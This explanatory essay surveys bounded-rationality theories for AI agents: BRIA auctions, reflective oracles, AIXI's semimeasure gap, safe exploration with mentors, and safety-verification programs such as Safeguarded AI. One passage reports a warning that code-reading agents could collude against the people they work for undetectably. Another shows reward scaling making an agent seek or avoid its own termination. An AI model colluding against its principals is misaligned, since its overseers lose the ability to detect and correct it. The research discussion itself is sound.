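A logical inductor's estimates for the options an agent rejects can stay wrong forever. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and each time uses a logical inductor to estimate how much money each choice would bring. A trader that holds most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing. The agent therefore takes the $5 bill, which cancels every bet about what taking the $10 bill would bring. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bet the next time.

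*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by making hypotheses compete to choose the agent's action. A hypothesis that overestimates the reward of the action it recommends loses money when the agent takes that action. An agent that meets the paper's standard is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

### When an option's value depends on the choice

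An agent may be unable to work out the expected utility of its options. Suppose one option pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1, and another pays a certain 60 cents. Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, so its only guidance is to calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the 60 cents.

More computing power doesn't help when an agent's choice determines what its options are worth. Suppose option A pays 50 cents, and option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and nothing otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knows it will choose A, B is worth $1 and it should choose B. If it knows it will choose B, B is worth nothing and it should choose A. So no deterministic agent can both know its choice here and make the best one.

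In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turn a similar puzzle into a way to make money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whatever the buyer believes about her prediction, he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. If he follows causal decision theory, he values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box he buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. If the seller offers in advance to call off the sale for 20 cents, he will foresee the larger loss and pay, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

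A buyer who tossed a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and that a seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could empty both boxes. Anyone who has a deterministic program's code can also predict exactly what it will do.

### Promises and records

In each round, a BRIA faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate of that reward. The theory assigns no reward to the options that the agent didn't take. A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The designer chooses a class of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time limit. The agent must then meet two conditions:

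1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests. In the rounds where it promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must tend to minus infinity.

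Together, the conditions solve the puzzle about A and B. Following a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 always yields the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero. The agent's estimate can therefore be below 0.5 in only finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, the agent must receive at least 0.5 on average. Since B yields nothing whenever the agent chooses it, the agent must choose A in nearly every round.

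A simpler rule would be to follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward, but this can fail if the tests are unfair. Suppose the agent can choose 0.1 or 0.4 in poor rounds, and 0.6 or 0.9 in rich rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number. Another recommends the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent tests the first only in poor rounds and the second only in rich rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule favors the worse hypothesis. With promises, the first hypothesis can promise 0.9 in rich rounds, and the agent then has to test that promise or match it.

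### An auction with two hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues meet both conditions with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance after each round, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

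In the puzzle about A and B, suppose the hypothesis Safe recommends A and promises 0.5, and the hypothesis Bold recommends B and promises 0.9. Each starts with wealth 1 and receives an allowance of 1/(2n) after round n.

| Round | Safe's bid | Bold's bid | Agent's choice | Reward | Bold's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 0 | 0.25 |
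| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | A | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | B | 0 | 0.10 |

Bold next wins in rounds 13, 35 and 95. Each wait is about 2.7 times as long as the one before, so Bold wins only 15 of the first million rounds. Its record falls by 0.9 with each win and so tends to minus infinity, as the coverage condition requires.

The agent's overestimates also stay small on average, because each one reduces a hypothesis's wealth by the same amount, and that wealth never falls below zero. The overestimates can't total more than the starting wealth plus all the allowances, which is about 16.4 over a million rounds.

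With infinitely many hypotheses, those further down the list must get smaller allowances. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) after round n. If hypothesis 10 starts with nothing, it needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies their requirements and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but it lets bad hypotheses be tested many more times. The order of the list and the size of the allowances affect how fast the agent learns, much as a prior over possible worlds would, although the agent has no such prior.

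The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Apart from trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. If one could, some hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

### Sure rewards and unpredictable digits

The argument for choosing A applies to any option whose reward has a guaranteed minimum, provided the agent can quickly identify the option and calculate the minimum. A BRIA's average reward eventually at least matches the average of those minimums. So if it can always decline without losing anything, nobody can make it lose money on average in the long run.

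Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a bet that pays the binary digit of pi at position 2^t (1 or 0) and a known amount x that varies from round to round. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the digits are pseudorandom relative to the agent's computing limits, so in the long run 1s and 0s are equally common in the rounds when the agent chooses to test a hypothesis.

A hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49 therefore gains about 0.01 per test on average. Its record can't keep falling, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument applies to every promise below 0.5. In nearly all rounds, the agent must then take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2.

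A BRIA can therefore make good decisions about facts it can't calculate, but unlike a logical inductor, it won't necessarily come to give logically related claims consistent probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stricter criterion could ensure both good decisions and consistent probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing always yields the full box's contents, so a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises that reward is always accurate. A BRIA therefore learns to one-box, as evidential decision theory recommends. If it repeatedly meets the seller with the two boxes, it learns to do at least as well as it would by buying nothing.

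Learning theory usually requires agents to have low regret, which can make them earn less. Let p be the probability that an agent one-boxes, and suppose that one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because two-boxing would have paid 1. An agent that always two-boxes earns 0.25 and has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues take this as a reason not to require low regret, although a causal decision theorist would say that the two-boxer chose correctly in a bad situation.

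In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's expectation of what an action would bring should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action, because otherwise someone can make a Dutch book against it. He concedes that evidential agents behave foolishly in the Troll Bridge puzzle, where a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning. The agent's own proofs lead it never to cross.

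A BRIA also differs from an infra-Bayesian agent in counterfactual mugging. It learns to refuse the predictor's request for $100, because refusing always saves the money and only the reward in the current round counts in the theory.

### Games between BRIAs

Suppose two BRIAs play the prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move, which here is the 0.2 it can guarantee by defecting.

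They also prove that for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of BRIAs ends up arbitrarily close to that mix. To get cooperation, both agents can estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 90% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 earns 0.2 in each test, so its record falls by 0.7 each time. Each agent averages at least 0.54, so its estimate of 0.5 is not too high.

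Game theorists already knew that players may cooperate in a repeated game to protect their future rewards, but these agents care only about the current round. They cooperate because each has learned from its tests that defecting brings a low reward. Defecting does badly in these tests only because the agents coordinate so that each defects whenever the other is testing. If one had cooperated during the other's test, defecting would have earned the other 1, as high a reward as the hypothesis promised. The theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that two separately designed ones will. It also allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

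Oesterheld also studies games between programs that can read each other's code. In AXRP's episode *49* (2026), he discusses programs that choose by simulating their opponents. *Math for AI safety* warns that such agents could collude against the people they work for in ways humans can't detect, and calls nearly all of this area unexplored. It also describes a proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer to change the agents' available actions and incentives so that none of the people they work for does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative in which each agent has a prior over whole universes that include its own actions.

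### Tests that an agent can't survive

The coverage condition requires endless tests, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose option B also had a 10% chance of destroying the agent each time it was tested. With 15 tests in the first million rounds, the agent would have about a 21% chance of surviving them. Since the tests never stop, it would almost certainly be destroyed eventually. This isn't a failure under the criterion, because the auction meets both conditions for any sequence of rewards, including one that stays at zero after a disaster.

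Other theories of learning have the same problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment has to explore every trap, in case one hides treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They count losing this ability as incapacitation, since even access to a pen gives a person some capacity for self-harm. Their proof assumes that the agent can't secure nearly maximal reward forever. There is a similar exception for BRIAs, because no hypothesis can promise more than the agent's estimate when that estimate is already 1.

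A designer could leave dangerous hypotheses out of the class, but would need to know in advance which ones they were. Maximin can keep an agent out of traps, but the agent may then never learn that a suspicious option is safe.

A more promising approach is to let the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

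In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. They calculate its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying its chances in each round, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. They prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and if actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones.

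*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks questions falls to zero, even if it never sees the same situation twice. But the bound on total regret after T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10^22 times as many rounds.

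A mentor also doesn't make a BRIA plan ahead. Planning would require hypotheses to bid on plans that last several rounds, and it isn't clear what rules the auction should have. Suppose rewards can exceed 1, and an action yields a reward of 15 if a later coin toss lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. A hypothesis should bid up to 10 for it. But if a rival can force a sale after the toss by offering slightly more than 10, it will do so only after heads. The original bidder then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it will bid too little for a good plan. If the rules forbid forced sales, a hypothesis that becomes rich early can hold on to long plans and shut out better ones.

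## Two repairs of the universal Bayesian agent AIXI

Logical inductors and BRIAs replace the Bayesian agent with a market or an auction. Other researchers have kept the Bayesian agent and tried to fix two problems with AIXI. Its hypotheses generally leave out worlds that contain a second AIXI, and the probabilities its universal prior assigns can add up to less than one. The first repair gives every agent access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The second reinterprets the missing probability and leaves AIXI's mathematics almost unchanged.

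### An oracle that may answer at random

In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions no program could answer alone. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, reports whether any given program ever stops. It wouldn't help two players who each try to predict the other, because it covers only ordinary programs, and players who used it would be programs that consult an oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that covers programs with access to the same oracle. A question consists of a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a number p. The oracle follows three rules:

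1. If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
2. If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always returned no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the third rule permits a random answer.

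Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle follows these rules for every program at once. Logical induction guarantees its fixed point by allowing only continuous traders. Here, the fixed point exists because the oracle can randomize, saying yes with any probability between 0 and 1.

### Matching pennies between two machines

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins $1 if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 if they differ. Suppose both are programs and each knows the other's code. If each simulates the other, neither ever finishes.

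With a reflective oracle, each player needs to ask only one question. The player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected winnings from heads − expected winnings from tails + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this probability is above one half. The player shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. This picks the better action whenever one is better.

Let a be the probability that Ann shows heads, and b the probability that Bob does. Ann expects to win b dollars with heads and 1 − b with tails, so the formula gives b. For Bob it gives 1 − a. If b were above one half, the oracle's answer would make Ann always show heads, so a would be 1. Bob's formula would then give 0, so he would always show tails and b would be 0, which is a contradiction. If b were below one half, Ann would always show tails, Bob would always show heads, and b would be 1, which is also a contradiction.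 So b must be one half, and a must be one half by similar reasoning.

Game theorists recommend the same behavior, but they have to list the players and treat them differently from everything else in the world. Here, Bob is just another part of Ann's environment. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

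They also prove the converse, that every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach when their reasoning alone does not. For example, if two approaching drivers only need to pick the same side of the road, both keep left under one oracle and right under another.

### Hypotheses that include their own users

Ann and Bob knew each other's programs, but a player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy needs a prior over the possibilities. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategy in the class they face.

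A small class can have this property. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, one of them is a best response. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it may no longer contain a best response.

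*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses the class of everything a program can do with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This includes every computable strategy, as well as the Bayesian mixture over the whole class and a best response to that mixture, because a program can compute both with the oracle. A Bayesian agent with a prior over the class therefore gives positive probability to a world that contains other agents like itself.

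In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, and they supply the proof. If Bayesian players share a reflective oracle and know the rules of a computable repeated game, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

This seems to conflict with a 2001 result of Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Suppose someone adds a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. The two actions are then almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players have no reason to randomize. But if both play predictably, they can't both predict each other and respond rationally.

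Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theory doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value. Every mixture gives some weight to programs that never produce an output, and the oracle assigns outputs to those programs, so it can adjust each player's beliefs until the two actions tie. This avoids the impossibility result, but it makes learning depend on an exact tie that only the oracle can maintain.

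### What a computer can approximate

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the probability that the oracle would answer yes to a question about the program itself, and then act to make the more likely answer wrong.

However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. At stage k, the program looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any table that already breaks the rules. If it can't extend a table to the next stage, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many tables,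 so the approximations to every answer eventually converge.

The best policies for agents that use this reflective oracle are also limit-computable. AIXI's choices are not, partly because AIXI would have to detect exact ties between actions. An agent with the oracle doesn't have to detect them, because the oracle may answer at random when actions tie.

The choice of oracle is arbitrary, as is the choice of universal machine. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, is computable relative to some reflective oracle. Such an oracle can encode the distribution in its answers about a program that never produces any output.

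### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Ann could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each may have a dogmatic prior that makes any change of policy look ruinous. If so, neither experiments, and they never reach an equilibrium, although both priors contain the truth.

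Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents in any computable game do this, the probability that each one's policy is nearly a best response tends to 1. The agents needn't know at the start that other players exist. But they no longer maximize expected reward under their own beliefs, and their experiments can be dangerous in a world with traps.

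### Agents that predict themselves

Ordinary AIXI predicts what it will observe, but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both the agent's observations and its actions. So the agent has to learn about itself as well as its surroundings, and its own behavior can be evidence about other agents.

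The universal prior supports this kind of inference. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description includes the shared program only once. The prior therefore favors universes whose inhabitants resemble each other.

Suppose such an agent plays the BRIAs' prisoner's dilemma (0.6 each if both cooperate, 0.2 each if both defect, and 1 for a lone defector with 0 for the other player) against a possible copy of itself. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whatever that choice is. Cooperating has an expected reward of 0.6m, and defecting has 0.2m + (1 − m). Cooperation is better when m is above 5/7 (about 71%). This is evidential reasoning, and a causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy.

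The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth about their universe approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

To construct such agents, the paper extends reflective oracles and introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a single universal mixture, which covers programs that can consult that same oracle. If a program produces no output, its probability is left out of the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle would arbitrarily assign that probability to some output. With the inductor, however, all agents must share one prior, can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, and can plan only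 a fixed number of steps ahead. An agent with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

### Has anyone solved the problem?

The papers on reflective oracles describe their result as a general solution. Kosoy and Pathak disagree, writing that the search for a "general and natural" class that contains its own learner "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles".

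Much of the disagreement is probably about what "natural" means. Bayesian agents of equal power can provably have consistent beliefs about each other, which earlier impossibility results had made doubtful. But the proof assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The theory doesn't explain how learners designed separately by different people would come to give the same answers to undecided questions.

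### Missing probability as death

A reflective oracle removes the gap in a semimeasure by assigning the missing probability to particular outputs. The second repair keeps the gap and asks what it means. If M(x) is the universal probability that a sequence begins with x, then the amount that goes missing after x, called the semimeasure loss, is

M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1).

The loss comes from programs that print x and then nothing more. Nobody can simply delete them from the mixture, because no algorithm can identify them all.

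Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent whose observations end can take no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

The result depends heavily on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, the agent seeks death, because death counts as a reward of 0, which is now the highest possible. Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's behavior.

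Martin and colleagues also show that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the gap can equally well represent total ignorance about what comes next. On this reading, a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions, but the world may go on. The semimeasure then corresponds to the credal set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

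Suppose there are two possible outcomes. The prior gives probability 0.5 to an outcome worth 1 and probability 0.3 to an outcome worth 0.5, which leaves 0.2 missing. If the missing probability is a chance of death, and death is worth 0, the expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

If it represents ignorance, an agent that uses maximin considers the worst way to distribute it. It can go only to the two possible outcomes, so in the worst case all of it goes to the one worth 0.5:

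0.5 × 1 + (0.3 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.75.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate this worst case with a Choquet integral, which adds up, over all levels of value, the probability of getting at least that much. The agent is certain to get at least 0.5, which contributes 0.5. Its probability of getting the other 0.5 is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is again 0.75.

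In this example, the pessimistic reading gives the higher value because death is worse than any other possible outcome. If a third outcome worth 0 were also possible, the missing 0.2 would go to it in the worst case, and both readings would give 0.65. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree whenever rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is always possible. The worst continuation of a history is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

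AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so one can describe ordinary AIXI as a maximin agent with a credal set without changing its choices. The contrast between a precise Bayesian prior and a set of distributions is therefore less sharp than it seemed, at least for the universal prior.

### When the two readings disagree

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which 0 isn't a possible reward. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the agent receives anything. Successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the ignorance reading, the worst case after a history ends is a reward of 1 in every later round.

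| Reading and rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rewards of 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards of 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death, every reward lowered by 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, every reward lowered by 2 | −1 | −2/3 |

With the original rewards, an agent that treats the end of the history as death plays safe, while an agent that treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst takes the risk. Lowering every reward by 2 reverses the first agent's preference but not the second's. The ignorance interpretation therefore removes the odd dependence on where the reward scale has its zero. But if the end of the history really meant that the agent was destroyed, the second agent would be taking a risk for rewards it could never receive.

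The ignorance reading also makes values easier to approximate. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may have stopped for good or may be about to print. If a computer provisionally assumes the worst continuation, any later output can only raise its estimate of the value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value of the best policy can then be approximated from below, as long as the utility function can be too. On the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative, because a program that seemed to have ended with no further negative rewards may resume and produce a reward of −1. Even on the ignorance reading, the computer can never determine how far its estimate is below the true value, so it may not be able to tell which of two actions is better.

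### Is there a reason to assume the worst?

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. A companion essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, is more critical of both readings. It argues that the universal prior tends to predict that sequences will end after histories with short descriptions. Some of these histories may correspond to the agent's destruction, but many may have nothing to do with it. AIXI could also foresee its destruction without expecting the sequence to end, for example by predicting a blank screen and actions that no longer have an effect.

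According to the essay, there is no philosophical reason to be pessimistic either. A commenter replied that an agent can't improve what it knows nothing about, so the unknown part of the future will probably go worse than the part it controls. This supports a little caution, but not planning for the worst case.

The essay prefers Solomonoff's own remedy of rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the two-outcome example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected value is about 0.81. According to the essay, the rescaled prior can learn to predict selected bits of a sequence even when an adversary controls others, while the original prior fails. Infra-Bayesians use partial hypotheses for the same task, as in their example where every other bit is 0. But rescaling only helps with prediction, and an agent that acts gets no guarantee from it about the bits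 it can't predict.

### Logical facts under the two repairs

A reflective oracle doesn't make an agent uncertain about mathematics. For example, a program could calculate the digit of pi at position 10^50 and output 1 if it is a 7. The program eventually stops, so the oracle's rules require a correct answer about its output. An agent with the oracle can find out at once whether the digit is a 7, so it doesn't need to assign that a probability of 10%.

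The ignorance reading leaves more room for doubt when a computer can only approximate the universal prior. A program that hasn't finished its calculation makes no prediction yet, so its share of the probability is missing. Like an infra-Bayesian, a maximin agent relying on that program alone would pay nothing for a ticket on the digit. The essay suggests that this approach may be only "a poor man's logical induction", because it ignores how unfinished calculations are related.

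## Proposals for specifying how an AI system should reason

Three research programs have tried to build a theory of probability into the design of safe AI systems. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that includes infra-Bayesianism. Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), develops tools for proving that AI systems stay within agreed limits, using models of the world that allow for Knightian uncertainty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps an ordinary Bayesian prior but judges each action by the most worrying hypotheses that are still plausible.

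### One decision under three rules

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and a safety check must block it if the chance of serious harm exceeds 2%. The check uses three models of the world.

| Model | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian takes the weighted average:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0068.

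This is below 0.02, so the check allows the action, although model C accounts for almost three quarters of the total. Under maximin, with Knightian uncertainty among the three models, only the worst case of 0.5 counts, so the check blocks the action. It would do so even if model C had a probability of one in a billion. A third rule ignores models that are much less probable than the others and takes the worst case among the rest. This rule blocks the action if it keeps C and allows it if it drops C, because the worst case is then at most 0.01.

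If the posterior probabilities are right, the Bayesian answer is too, and about 0.7% of many decisions like this one would lead to harm. The reason to be more cautious is that the probabilities may come from a poor prior, or none of the models may be true.

### Kosoy's case for incomplete hypotheses

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that with a theory of agents, one could prove that an AI design is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its users want. The proof would still rest on assumptions, just as a security proof for a protocol may assume that users choose passwords that are hard to guess. But people could examine those assumptions directly instead of trusting a long chain of informal arguments. Experiments alone are a weak substitute, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will carry over to larger systems or different algorithms.

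The theory has to establish what an agent can learn and how fast. If a safety plan relies on an AI system learning its users' values, for instance, someone has to show that the available data are enough. A Bayesian agent's optimality doesn't show this, because it only means that the agent does well on average over the universes in its prior. We live in only one universe, and Kosoy argues that no realistic agent's prior will include it. The agenda therefore aims for guarantees that hold even when every hypothesis describes the universe incompletely.

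Incomplete hypotheses can change the decision in the example. If A, B and C are complete models with ordinary weights, an infra-Bayesian gets the same 0.0068 as a Bayesian. But if model A doesn't specify how a second AI system will respond to the action, and the worst response would raise A's chance of harm to 0.03, the infra-Bayesian uses 0.03. The weighted total is then 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0329, and the check blocks the action. A Bayesian would have to assign a probability to that response.

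Even a true and simple hypothesis can take a very long time to learn. Suppose a terminal pays a reward only after the agent enters the right 20-bit password. The password adds just 20 bits to the description of the world, but an agent that has to guess needs about half a million attempts on average. So no agent can be guaranteed to keep its regret small whenever the truth has a short description. Kosoy treats this as a fault in the usual definition of a guarantee, not in the agent.

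### What the agenda has delivered

The main results up to late 2026 are theorems about learning. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad class of decision problems with incomplete hypotheses. According to *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), the algorithm behind their upper bound forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them, which connects two theories that had developed separately. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient learner for a narrow class of robust bandits and called it a small step towards solving alignment.

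The agenda also proposes handling logical uncertainty with a "metacognitive" agent, which can run programs and observe their outputs as well as act on the outside world. Such an agent can hold the hypothesis that the world behaves like a particular program without knowing everything the program implies, and can learn more by experimenting with computations. Kosoy considers logical induction insufficient for this purpose because a logical inductor passively receives theorems in a fixed order and has no useful guarantee about how fast it learns. Its guarantees also concern beliefs, while Kosoy wants guarantees that the agent will achieve its goals.

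The agenda lacks a proof that any particular AI design is aligned. Its candidate, Physicalist Superimitation, is a hypothetical procedure by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the approach would lead to a solution, but unsure that the solution would arrive in time. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a group of two people that had spent about $400,000 in the past year, some of it from ARIA.

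### Imprecise world models in Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI grew out of a wider approach called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines it by three components: a world model, a safety specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Where feasible, the world model should include too many possible effects rather than too few.

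In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) explains that ordinary testing isn't enough because testers can try only a finite number of questions, and a system that passes them all may still fail on another. Dalrymple wants a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. A specification might, for example, limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

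Such a guarantee has to account for two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers who model a power grid may have good statistics on how demand varies, but know only the limits within which a neighboring operator might react. Dalrymple's modeling language is meant to represent the first kind with probabilities and the second with Knightian uncertainty. One planned verification method searches for the worst case among the possibilities the model leaves open. If the grid stays safe in that case, the engineers don't have to estimate how probable each reaction is.

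In the three-model example, the result depends on how the engineers express their doubt. The verifier uses 0.5 and blocks the action if they leave the choice among A, B and C open, but it uses 0.0068 if they assign the models their posterior probabilities.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs of safety, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A simple, trusted program would check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that found it. A backup would take over whenever the proof for the controller's chosen action failed.

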